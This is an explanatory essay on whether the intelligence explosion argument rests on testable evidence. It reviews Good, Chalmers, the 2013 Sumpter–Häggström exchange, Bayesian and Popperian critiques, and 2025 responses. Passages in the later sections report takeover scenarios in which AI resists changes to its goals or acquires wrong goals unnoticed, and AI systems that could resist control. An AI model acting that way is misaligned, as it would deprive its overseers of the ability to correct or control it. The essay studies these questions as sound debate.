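# The objection that the intelligence explosion argument rests on no data and no testable model

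## The intelligence explosion argument and the charge that it cannot be tested

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next. The idea starts from the fact that building AI is intellectual work. If AI systems could do enough of that work, better AI would improve the research that produces still better AI. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades.

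In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, the applied mathematician David Sumpter (2013) objected that the argument for an intelligence explosion had no connection to observation, so nobody could tell from evidence whether it was right. He called the argument nonsense in that sense, and took no position on whether an explosion would happen. Other critics reply that machines cannot be intelligent, or that progress will slow down before an explosion occurs.

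### Good's argument

Most accounts trace the argument to Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking the German Enigma cipher. In an early sketch, Good (1962) reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more money. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage there would be "an explosive development in science".

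Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, dropped the lizard and argued from a definition. Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human can.
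4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. Therefore, once an ultraintelligent machine exists, machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are close to true by definition. The argument depends mainly on step 4, the repetition, which Good never spelled out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes it as implicit in the passage.

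The argument has a gap, because a machine that designs better than any human might still be unable to design a machine better than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that the first such machine could do so. If humans designed it, it is no better than the best machine humans can design, so a designer better than humans can design something better. This reasoning covers only the first round. Every later round needs a further assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place for an opponent to resist. Intelligence may have a ceiling, returns may diminish, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. The thesis need not hold for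 ever, though, since a hundred sizeable steps, say, might be enough.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Talk of an intelligence explosion usually mixes three claims: that machines could exceed human intelligence, that AI could improve AI, and that these improvements would quickly build on one another. Sumpter read one example, Luke Muehlhauser's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013), before writing his objection. Muehlhauser is a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He opens the book by claiming that machines will surpass human intelligence some time this century, and calls that event the "intelligence explosion". But machines could surpass people after decades of ordinary research by humans, without any feedback loop.

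AI can also improve AI without any explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later chapter of the same book, Muehlhauser gives the example of Eurisko, an early program that could modify its own rules of thumb. Some of the modified rules worked noticeably better and produced a few further modifications, but the process then stalled. Starting the loop does not require a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the argument, wrote a technical report on it in 2013, and the announcement *New report* describes Good's starting point as "probably much too strong", meaning that it is sufficient for an explosion but far above what is necessary. Chalmers also allows that a system well below human level could start the process if it was good at improving itself.

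The evidence for the three claims is now very uneven. The AI company behind the Claude models published, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, internal data up to May 2026 indicating that AI already speeds up the development of AI. So AI improving AI is something people can observe. Anthropic adds that a system able to design its own successor without human help does not yet exist and is not inevitable. (Anthropic keeps the term "recursive self-improvement" for that fully autonomous case. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it much more widely, including to gains that fizzle out, and the wider sense is the better one for this dispute because it leaves open how the process ends.)

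The remaining dispute is mostly about the growth claim. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and questions only the speed and duration of the growth that is supposed to follow. His arithmetic shows how heavily the argument depends on that speed. If machine intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which would be an enormous change but still a slow takeoff.

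### A loop that dies away and a loop that grows

A microphone in front of a loudspeaker forms a feedback loop. The microphone picks up sound from the loudspeaker, an amplifier boosts it, and the loudspeaker plays it back towards the microphone. At low volume, each pass returns less sound than the one before, so a cough in the room fades as a faint echo. Above a certain volume, each pass returns more, and the same cough builds into a howl. Whether the sound fades or builds depends on the ratio of the sound that comes back to the sound that went in.

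The gains from AI self-improvement could shrink with each generation or keep compounding. Chalmers gives an example of shrinking gains, in which a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total improvement never gets much past 21 percent. If every generation instead gained 10 percent, fifty generations would multiply the starting level more than a hundredfold. How long that would take depends on the length of each generation.

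The howl also stops growing eventually, because the amplifier has a maximum output. Thorstad makes the same point about world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 extended the accelerating curve and gave an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations instead projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Chalmers accepts that physics limits machine intelligence too, but thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near those limits. Defenders of the argument need a loop that grows for long enough, which depends on the counterpart of the volume setting. Sumpter's complaint is largely about whether anybody in 2013 had measured that quantity or knew how to.

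### Falsifiable, supported, revisable

The philosopher Karl Popper called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the example that most impressed him was Einstein's theory of relativity. The theory implied that heavy bodies deflect passing light, which seemed highly improbable under the physics of the day, and Arthur Eddington's 1919 observations could have shown that they do not. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would contradict psychoanalysis in the same way.

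Versions of the intelligence explosion argument differ in how testable they are. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. That deadline passed with no such machine, though one miss does not strictly refute a forecast made at better than even odds. Without a date, the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen some day is consistent with anything anyone could observe beforehand. Chalmers's version lies in between. He expects human-level AI within centuries and superintelligence within decades of that, "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention. He keeps this list short on purpose, because his conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that stopped an explosion counted as a defeater. Even so, his timescale is so long that no one reading his paper in 2010 could expect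 to live to see it refuted.

The argument's claim about growth is also hard to check until people agree on how to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that for any scale of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

Few observations settle a question outright, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for the many that only shift it. The prior is the probability that a person gives a hypothesis before seeing some data, and the posterior is the probability after seeing them. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the data: how many times more probable they are under one hypothesis than under another. When the other hypothesis is simply that the first is false, the rule is

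posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses American mortality figures. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died that year, so the prior probability that a randomly chosen member of that group died is a little under 0.9 percent. Of those who died, 57 percent were 75 or older, compared with 5.6 percent of those who survived. Learning that the person was 75 or older therefore gives a Bayes factor of 57 divided by 5.6, or about 10, and raises the probability of death to 8.2 percent.

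In this example, the data are strong, yet the hypothesis remains improbable because it started from a low prior. Thorstad understands the demand for extraordinary evidence in this way. An extraordinary claim is one with a low prior, so it takes a large Bayes factor to make it credible. If the data are about equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, the Bayes factor is close to 1 and the probability stays about where it was, however many data there are. To show that an intelligence explosion has support, a defender must therefore cite facts about computers that are more probable if an explosion is coming than if it is not.

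A belief is revisable if its holder would change it when the data went against it. Good, for example, did not believe in God, but according to Gizmodo he gave God's existence a small positive probability, because no evidence can change a probability of zero. Revision can also be dishonest. Popper thought that Marxism began as a predictive theory, and that when its predictions failed, its followers added assumptions only to make it fit the facts. He therefore demanded that people agree in advance on which observations would count as a refutation.

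### The exchange of October 2013

Sumpter, a professor at Uppsala University, made his objection on the blog of the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. Häggström often wrote there about possible futures with advanced AI, and readers who otherwise liked the blog complained that he gave such scenarios far too much credit. He thought they might have a point, so he invited Sumpter to explain why the scenarios left him unimpressed, and published the answer on 22 October 2013.

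Sumpter had read Muehlhauser's book, browsed a few articles by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and looked at work by Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who has proposed a mathematical theory of general intelligence. He enjoyed some of it and found no logical mistakes, but he judged the arguments "scientifically useless and not related to any sense data" (observations that could count for or against a claim). He admitted that he had not reviewed the literature completely, which weakens his charge against the field as a whole, though not against the works he read.

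Häggström (2013) replied a day later in *No nonsense*. He took Sumpter to be claiming that the intelligence explosion is not a scientific topic and that it is very unlikely to happen, and he disputed both claims. In the comments, Sumpter denied making the second claim, noting that he had said he did not know whether the idea was true. Häggström described himself as agnostic about the likelihood. They were therefore arguing about whether the existing work on the intelligence explosion deserved to be called science, not about whether one would happen.

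Sumpter wrote that scientists make models, derive predictions, test these against data and revise the models. He did not tie this standard to any school of philosophy, so scientists could be Bayesians or Popperians. By this standard, his charge divides into three questions.

Häggström asked whether Sumpter wanted data that could inform a theory of the intelligence explosion or data that would conclusively show such an explosion to be possible and likely. They agreed that no data of the second kind existed. Sumpter was asking for the first kind and thought there was too little of it to build on, while Häggström believed he had already given examples.

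A theory can draw on many true observations and still fit any outcome. To be testable, the intelligence explosion argument needs a model with measurable parts, and values of those parts at which the argument would fail.

Even a sharp forecast is of little use if the people who hold the view explain away every miss instead of changing their minds. In 2013, more than a decade after Good's twentieth-century deadline, people were still making the argument. Its defenders could fairly answer that he had been wrong about when the first ultraintelligent machine would exist, which is a separate matter from what would happen after that. This answer may be an honest correction or the kind of rescue Popper complained about, and we can tell which by looking at how the same people respond when their own forecasts are tested.

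## The critics' case: no observations from which to build a model

Sumpter put his objection as a story set in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago. A farmer sees a wheeled chariot for the first time and wonders where it will lead. Perhaps some other power will one day replace the horses, tracks will cover the planet, and people will travel at twenty times running speed. Chariots might even fly to the next town and drop bombs, one of them perhaps strong enough to destroy a city. The neighbours call this nonsense and tell the farmer to get on with the harvest. The farmer then wonders whether a chariot could carry the crops, and builds a four-wheeled waggon.

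Sumpter calls the forecast of flying bombers M1 and that of a four-wheeled waggon M2. He grants that M1 is more or less right about the next 5,000 years, but still sides with the neighbours. The farmer learns nothing about flight or explosives from watching a chariot roll past, and so had no grounds for M1 at the time. The farmer does learn something about waggons. Someone who has seen two wheels carry a load can reasonably try four, and will soon know whether it works.

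### Why a correct forecast can still be nonsense

Sumpter's "nonsense" is a judgement about the support a forecaster had. A forecast can lack support and still come true, just as a person who dreams of the winning lottery number and bets on it picks correctly without knowing it would win.

The story makes this hard to accept because Sumpter chose a forecaster who turned out to be right. The same chariot could have led other farmers to imagine chariots that pull the sun across the sky or carry the dead to their gods, and seeing a chariot gave no more reason to expect bombers than to expect those. Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's list of futures that were promised in his childhood but never arrived: domed cities, jet-pack commuting, underwater cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars. Pinker concluded that being able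 to picture a future is no reason to think it likely, or even possible.

The farmer can put the waggon, unlike the bomber, through the scientist's loop of model, prediction, test and revision. If the axle breaks under a full load, the farmer fits a thicker one and has learned something about axles. With the bomber, the farmer can only add detail. Sumpter thought that some writers on advanced AI were in the same position. Hutter, in his view, hoped to reason his way to the properties of a general AI by choosing the right formalism. Muehlhauser listed some weaknesses of human judgement, noted that computers are good at searching, and concluded that humanity stands at "a crucial moment in Earth's history".

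Sumpter's own list of models worth testing in 2013 was deliberately modest. It included a phone that could do more on request than call his wife, a person-sized robot that could walk for two minutes in a light gust without falling over, and a climate forecast with a reasonable confidence interval. Engineers and scientists were already working on such things, and he thought they were right to, because they would soon find out how well each attempt worked.

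### A hypothesis without a model

In the post, "model" covered both a forecast and the reasoning behind it. Sumpter clarified the objection by separating the two in the comments under Häggström's reply. A hypothesis is a statement whose truth somebody wants to know, such as that an intelligence explosion will happen. A model is a person's understanding of the underlying process, together with the method for turning that understanding into a degree of confidence in the hypothesis.

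An engineer who knows how earlier walking robots were designed and how they performed can, for example, estimate how long next year's robot will stay upright. The engineer can't use that knowledge to estimate whether a robot will one day be completely autonomous because, although the hypothesis is clear, the engineer has no model that applies to it.

Sumpter saw too many possible ways to model an intelligence explosion. He could start from developments in bioengineering, extrapolations of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), or the algorithms that had recently learned to play the quiz game *Jeopardy!*. Each model would have many parameters that he could not estimate. Some models would predict an explosion and others would not, and he knew of no data that would let him choose between them.

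Chalmers describes one series of gains that dies away and another that compounds. Both begin with a gain of 10 percent. Somebody who has observed only the first generation has the same evidence for a fizzle as for an explosion, and thinking more carefully about that one observation will not show which will follow. Observing a second generation would help a good deal.

Sumpter accepted that empirical support comes in degrees. The intelligence explosion has more of it than predictions that the world will end on a given date, and far less than climate science. He used "nonsense" for ideas that fall below a threshold of support, like the one a research funder needs when money is limited. Häggström had pointed out that nobody has tested whether a newborn would survive half an hour in fuming nitric acid, yet chemistry and physiology leave no doubt about the answer. Sumpter replied that such a study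 would not qualify for funding either, since everyone knows the outcome, so there is an upper threshold too.

The funding example makes the charge milder than the post's title suggests. A funder can reject a proposal for lack of data without calling the idea false, and can reconsider when data arrive. Häggström welcomed this as a retreat. He said that climate research already received at least a thousand times as much money as work on the intelligence explosion, so a little diversification might be sensible. Sumpter did not think a factor of a thousand was large, given how little data there was. He kept the word "nonsense" but also said that funders too often set their threshold close to what people have already done.

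Charles Darwin sailed round the world for five years, collected observations and talked to farmers about breeding before he sketched a tree of life. Sumpter suggested that readers check how much of *On the Origin of Species* is careful discussion of data and how much is theory, then do the same with an article on the intelligence explosion. He considered Yudkowsky's 2013 report a prime example of the wrong proportions, heavy on theory, logical argument and "historical name-dropping".

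This test is a fair way to judge a field's habits, because it looks at how people work without presupposing that their conclusion is false. It is less good at showing whether they have the right data. Sumpter noted that researchers interested in general AI could draw on vast quantities of material from neurobiology, brain scans, genetics, behavioural studies and learning algorithms. A book could describe all of it with Darwin's patience and still contain no estimate of how much one improvement in AI speeds up the next. Häggström thought he and Sumpter might disagree mainly about the proportion of deduction to observation. Both men allowed science to use both, but Häggström would accept a larger share of deduction when a question was enormously important and nobody could see another way to make progress on it.

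### The Bayesian step, with numbers

Sumpter also made a stronger claim in the post. He wrote that the farmer's neighbours were applying Bayes' theorem, and that the probability of M1 given the data was very low because M2 was so much more probable, but this inference is invalid.

M1 and M2 can both come true, as four-wheeled waggons and flying bombers both did. The probabilities of mutually exclusive forecasts can't add up to more than 1, so a high probability for one means low probabilities for the others. Compatible forecasts don't have this limit, so a farmer could give the waggon 99 percent and the bomber 60 percent without contradiction. We can therefore know that M2 is more probable than M1 without knowing whether M1's probability is 60 percent or one in a million.

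M1 should be compared with the hypothesis that flying bombers will never exist. A chariot is about as likely to pass the farm under either hypothesis, so the Bayes factor is close to 1 and seeing one should barely change the farmer's opinion of bombers. The same applies to the intelligence explosion if Sumpter was right about the data. Suppose somebody gives it a prior probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If everything observed so far is equally probable with or without a future explosion, the Bayes factor is 1 and the probability stays at 10 percent. The table shows what happens to three different priors when the data count tenfold against the hypothesis, not at all, or tenfold in its favour.

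| Prior probability | After a Bayes factor of 1/10 | After a Bayes factor of 1 | After a Bayes factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

The absence of relevant data neither supports belief in an intelligence explosion nor gives sceptics a reason to lower the probability they assign to one.

Sumpter had a more technical version, which averages over all possible values of a model's uncertain parameters. This averaging penalises vague models. Suppose one model implies that a quantity is a whole number from 1 to 10, and another that it is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, with every value equally probable. A measurement of 7 had a probability of 1 in 10 under the first model and 1 in 1,000 under the second, so it favours the first by a factor of 100. A theory of the intelligence explosion that could accommodate any rate of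 progress would deserve this penalty. But the penalty applies only once someone has made a relevant measurement, and the farmer has measured nothing to do with flight. Uncertainty about a bomber's wingspan doesn't change the probability of seeing a chariot.

Adding detail to a forecast does lower its prior probability. If M1 requires five independent developments, each with a 50 percent chance, its prior is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. This may be what Sumpter meant when he wrote that the probability of a model tends to fall exponentially as data become scarcer, since each unmeasured part adds another way for the model to be wrong. This is a reasonable argument for being wary of elaborate scenarios, but it concerns the prior, so the farmer could have made it before seeing any chariot.

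### The half-marathon

Häggström took the post to mean that an intelligence explosion must be very unlikely because it would be so much harder to achieve than, say, a robot that keeps its balance. He answered by imagining himself at the start of the 2014 Göteborgsvarvet, a half-marathon he had finished in all 16 of his attempts. Running the full 21,097.5 metres is many times harder than running the first 500, yet he put his chance of finishing at about 0.97 and his chance of covering the first 500 at about 0.995.

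A runner must pass the 500-metre mark to finish the race, so finishing, the larger task, cannot be more probable than reaching the mark. How much less probable it is depends on how often runners who reach the mark go on to finish. On Häggström's figures, a runner like him who gets that far has a 0.97/0.995, or about 97.5 percent, chance of finishing. We therefore cannot conclude that a task is improbable just because it is difficult.

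Sumpter denied having called an intelligence explosion unlikely. He accepted Häggström's numbers because they come from a model of running that experience has confirmed, both for Häggström and for many people like him, and that gives sensible predictions for any distance from 500 metres to a marathon. Nobody had a comparable model of an intelligence explosion. The running example refutes the inference Häggström was attacking, but it also illustrates the kind of tested model Sumpter was asking for.

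A commenter called Anders M. made a similar argument about rockets. In 1919, a sceptic could have said that a trip to the Moon was extremely improbable because Robert Goddard, the best rocket builder alive, had trouble getting his rockets to fly straight for ten metres. Astronauts landed on the Moon fifty years later. Anders M. meant this as a point against Sumpter, but added that he could not see how anyone in 1919 could have judged whether a landing was likely, which is much the same position Sumpter held about the intelligence explosion.

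The part of the Bayesian argument that survives is its objection about priors. In the mortality example, the prior came from a count of deaths, but there is no such count of civilisations that built AI able to improve AI. One person might compare the intelligence explosion with past technological revolutions, and another with failed predictions of the end of the world, and they would arrive at different priors. If the data then don't change any of these priors, a probability of 10 percent mostly reflects which comparison a person chose.

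The same is true of a probability of 0.1 percent. A sceptic who is confident that no explosion will occur also needs a model, not just impressions of the field. In 2013 Sumpter offered his own impression as an empirical observation, saying that modern computer science was in crisis over its lack of progress and its charlatanism. He advised Häggström to visit a machine learning conference and talk to the researchers. Sumpter's impression proved a bad guide to the future, given the progress in AI over the following decade.

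### Prediction and prophecy

Popper had raised a related objection half a century earlier, against people who claimed to know where history was going. He distinguished conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought natural science mainly makes conditional predictions. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because they derive each prediction from conditional laws and the fact that the conditions hold. They can do this over long periods because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Human society is none of these, so the ability to predict eclipses is no reason to expect that anyone can predict revolutions.

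The intelligence explosion argument contains statements of both kinds. "If each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner, progress will accelerate" is conditional, and engineers could in principle look into it. Muehlhauser's claim that machines will surpass human intelligence this century is unconditional. To get from the first to the second, somebody has to show that the condition holds and will go on holding in a world of chip shortages, investors, laws and wars. Chalmers's phrase "absent defeaters" keeps his version closer to the conditional form, though it still ends in a timescale. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, a paper that applies Popper's critique to the idea, places speculation about the likelihood of the Singularity in a "border zone" between technological prediction and prophecy. Its reason is that people regard the Singularity both as a product of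 human ingenuity and as a sign of permanent limits on human reason. (The Singularity is another name for the intelligence explosion and the upheaval that is supposed to follow it.)

Masrani quotes a second argument from Popper in full in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, which attacks the view that the far future should dominate our moral priorities. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, but that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because knowing today what we will discover tomorrow would mean having already discovered it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. This applies especially to AI, where progress is largely new knowledge. Häggström quotes the essayist Nassim Taleb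 making a similar argument, that a Stone Age forecaster has to foresee the wheel or miss most of what follows, but anyone able to foresee the wheel already knows what it looks like and is well on the way to building it.

Forecasters can answer that they are estimating the pace of discovery and do not need to know its content. Chip makers kept to Moore's law for decades without knowing in advance which inventions would make it possible. Masrani replies that Moore's law is a trend, and trends stop. A child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Unlike a trend, a law of physics holds everywhere and always, so it can support a forecast for a distant date.

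Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute whom Masrani was answering, thought this argument proved too much, because social, economic and technological development are all impossible to predict in Popper's strict sense, yet nobody concludes that we should stop planning for them. He saw AI and climate forecasts as different "in degree but not in kind". He also thought people could use trends conditionally, for example to work out when computing power equal to a brain's would reach a certain price if Moore's law continued. Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, also discussed where Popper's critique goes too far and in what sense the study of long-range futures can be falsifiable.

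Popper's own rule permits Daniel's conditional forecast, but the forecast covers only the price of computing. How much intelligence that computing would produce depends on future discoveries. Popper's argument is strongest against people who say they know the outcome, including anyone who is sure that AI will level off at roughly human ability, since that is also a prediction about knowledge nobody has yet. It is weaker against someone who gives an explosion a 10 percent probability and is ready to revise it. Perone, like Sumpter, objects to the scientific status that some futurists claim for their predictions, not to the predictions themselves.

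### The objection in 2025

By late 2025, some critics were using a decade of rapid AI progress to restate the charge. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose work, they say, draws accusations that it will destroy the world. Most of their essay concerns what advanced AI would want, which is a separate dispute, but their standard of evidence applies equally to takeoff. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems that precede superintelligence, and they call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable".

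Newton's mechanics passed a test of this sort in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. The philosopher Imre Lakatos doubted that the search had put Newton's theory at risk. He argued that if Galle had seen nothing, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or some other obstacle and kept the theory. Defenders of the intelligence explosion who keep their view after a failed forecast are doing the same thing. But astronomers had reason to be patient with a theory that had already got so much right. A theory of takeoff would earn similar patience if it had correctly predicted something surprising about the AI of 2015 or 2025.

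Barnett and colleagues also dispute the shape of the takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and an "after", when it would win. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line, because most technologies develop in increments. They foresee an intermediate period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and compare those systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. Fast and slow takeoffs differ in how long that period lasts. Barnett and colleagues base their case on the history of other technologies, but the dispute is over whether AI that does its own research will follow that history.

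In a comment at the Effective Altruism Forum on the essay by Barnett and colleagues, a reader objected that logical arguments are valid tools too, and that the relevant behaviour might not appear until systems were very capable. If so, the missing evidence barely counts against the hypothesis (the Bayes factor stays near 1), but it doesn't support the hypothesis either. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, points to *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. Its fictional company improves its AI in steps, and nobody notices that an intermediate version has acquired the wrong goals. The story illustrates how people could fail to catch their mistakes in time even during a gradual takeoff, but it isn't evidence of how fast a real takeoff would go.

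In a section of *Humanity in the Age of AI* titled "Sixty Years Without Empirical Validation", El Louadi (2025) makes a different argument from Sumpter's, that an intelligence explosion should have left traces by now and has not. By El Louadi's account, every experiment in self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and human researchers, not AI models, conceived every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. El Louadi adds that performance rose smoothly with computing power, with no bend in the curve to suggest that AI was accelerating its own development, and that each gain took more effort, whereas a working feedback loop should have reduced the effort needed. El Louadi concludes that this lack of evidence demands "a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about a near-term catastrophe.

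The absence of a bend in the curve by 2025 counts against the argument only if the argument predicted one. In that case, the argument was testable and has failed a test. A critic therefore cannot use the missing bend against a version of the argument while also claiming that the same version makes no predictions.

Two of El Louadi's four pieces of evidence are also weaker than they look. El Louadi produced the smooth curve labelled as the observed trajectory by converting growth in computing power into predicted performance with a known scaling law, rather than directly from measurements of performance. The scaling law is itself smooth, so the curve could hardly have shown a bend. To show that the cost of progress is rising, El Louadi compares research spending, which grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, with annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.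 Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so a model that already gets 90 percent of the answers right cannot gain another 16 points, however much it has improved.

The observation about human researchers is more solid, but it limits how much we can conclude from sixty years without an explosion. Suppose the prior probability that an explosion will happen some day is again 10 percent. If the people who believed in it had given it an even chance of happening by 2025, its absence would have a Bayes factor of one half, and the probability would drop to about 5 percent. Good's version, which gave a twentieth-century date, should become less probable in this way. If they expected an explosion only once AI could do most of the work of AI research, and AI could not yet do so, its absence so far was almost certain whether or not one will eventually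 happen, and the probability stays close to 10 percent. For most of those sixty years, computers were far too weak to start the loop. El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration, and Anthropic's figures on how much AI now contributes to its own development came out the following year.

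## The defenders' case: an untestable conclusion can rest on testable parts

In his 2013 reply, Häggström called Sumpter's loop of model, prediction, test and revision "fair enough" as a criterion for science, and he did not ask for a looser standard for futurists. He was agnostic about the forecast itself. He disputed only the claims that all work on the subject fails Sumpter's criterion and that it must fail.

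According to a footnote in the reply, if the likelihood of an intelligence explosion is not a scientific topic, then it is also unscientific to say that an explosion is very unlikely. This is a problem for critics who say both that nobody can study whether an explosion will happen and that it won't, but not for Sumpter, who said he didn't know.

### What the three kinds of data support

Häggström gave three examples of relevant data: the exponential growth in hardware performance, the fact that nature has produced intelligent life at least once, and the growing body of knowledge about biases in human thinking. He wrote that none of these implies an explosion on its own. Theorists use them as inputs and would have to adjust their theories if they changed.

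Hardware growth is the easiest of the three to measure. If the trend continues, a forecaster can estimate how much computing a given sum will buy in a later year. A commenter called Emil made the familiar objection that trends stop. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a series of posts criticising Häggström's book *Here Be Dragons*, adds that growth may fall below the extrapolated curve long before it reaches any fundamental physical limit. Häggström accepts in the book that better hardware is not enough by itself, but he also illustrates the intelligence explosion with a toy model of Yudkowsky's that starts from Moore's law.

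In Yudkowsky's well-known illustration, computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, and then AI programs take over. After their first doubling they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Only the two-year figure comes from observation. The rest follows from assuming that every doubling needs the same amount of thought, which Moore's law does not establish. In 2013 Häggström called one of Yudkowsky's illustrations "extremely idealized and oversimplified", and said it may have been a mistake to use it with newcomers, who easily find holes in it and then think they have refuted the whole idea.

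Human beings show that the laws of physics permit intelligence. If evolution is also unlikely to have produced the best possible brain, then something more intelligent than a human is possible too. But one case is weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce, because anyone who asks the question must live somewhere it has already appeared, however rare that is. Evolution also provides no example of a mind redesigning itself. Emil pointed out that Swedes already experience, at least briefly each year, temperatures like those global warming is predicted to bring by 2100, whereas nobody has encountered an intelligence far above our own.

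The research on biases is less obviously relevant. It suggests that human thinking could be improved, and that people should not put much trust in their gut feelings about unprecedented events. The second point applies to both sides of the debate, because someone who underestimates unfamiliar dangers may also find a vivid story too convincing.

These examples refute Sumpter's wording, "not related to any sense data". If chips had stopped improving in 2014, anyone who expected an explosion around 2100 would have had reason to become less confident. But the examples mostly support the claim that machines could exceed human intelligence, and provide almost no evidence about whether AI's improvements to AI would compound.

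### Climate projections and nitric acid

Häggström expected Sumpter to object that the claim in need of a test was something like "an intelligence explosion is likely to happen around 2100", rather than the claims about chips and biases. Nobody in 2013 could test that prediction directly. Häggström answered that climate scientists are in the same position, because they cannot observe the distant future. They derive their projections from things they can observe, including the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. He argued that because science uses deduction as well as induction, a hypothesis can be scientific before anyone can test it.

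His nitric acid example takes this to the extreme. The conclusion is nearly certain because each step leading to it is nearly certain.

Doubt about a premise also carries over to the conclusion deduced from it. Suppose a conclusion needs four independent premises, three of which are 99 percent certain. If the fourth is also 99 percent certain, the probability that all four are true is about 96 percent. If the fourth could be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent probable, the figure for all four could be anywhere from about 5 to 92 percent, so the other three premises hardly reduce the uncertainty.

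The doubtful premise in the intelligence explosion argument is the return that AI gets from improving itself. Häggström himself said that a key part of the problem was whether k, roughly the further improvement that each unit of improvement leads to, is below 1 or far above it. In 2013 researchers had not even put the competing views into a form that data could rule out. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed doing so as the next step.

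Climate models contain a feedback too, so the comparison is closer than it first looks. Warm air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas and causes more warming. If each degree of warming leads to a further *f* degrees, then one initial degree eventually becomes

1 + *f* + *f*² + … = 1/(1 − *f*) degrees, as long as *f* is below 1.

Total warming is about 1.7 degrees if *f* is 0.4 and 2.5 degrees if *f* is 0.6. That difference matters a good deal to people living near the sea, but the warming levels off in both cases. If *f* could be either 0.6 or 1.5, scientists would not know whether the warming would level off, and k was uncertain in this way in 2013.

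Climate scientists can narrow the range by observing how water vapour changes with temperature. They can also check a whole model against the past, for example by starting it in 1900 and comparing its results with recorded temperatures. There has been no earlier intelligence explosion to check a model against. The comparison with climate science therefore shows that an untested conclusion can be scientific, but not that this one had much support.

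Häggström agreed that climate projections stood on "incomparably firmer ground", but attributed the difference to the youth of research on the intelligence explosion. In the comments, Sumpter replied that climate science had matured mainly because it had more data, and much less because people had had longer to think. Good's paper supports Sumpter on this point, since it was nearly fifty years old by then. Sumpter added that if the people Häggström cited were his PhD students, he would tell them to get their data right before building anything on it. He knew of no case in science where this kind of modelling had worked without a good base of data.

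Häggström thought it "a bit immodest" of Sumpter to assume that nobody else could find a promising line of research because he couldn't. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to end research in the field, but it does not supply the missing data. Other defenders admitted that data were lacking. In *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of objections and replies on the forum LessWrong, the reply to the complaint "Too much theory, not enough empirical evidence" refers to some existing and forthcoming work, then concedes that "even this is not enough".

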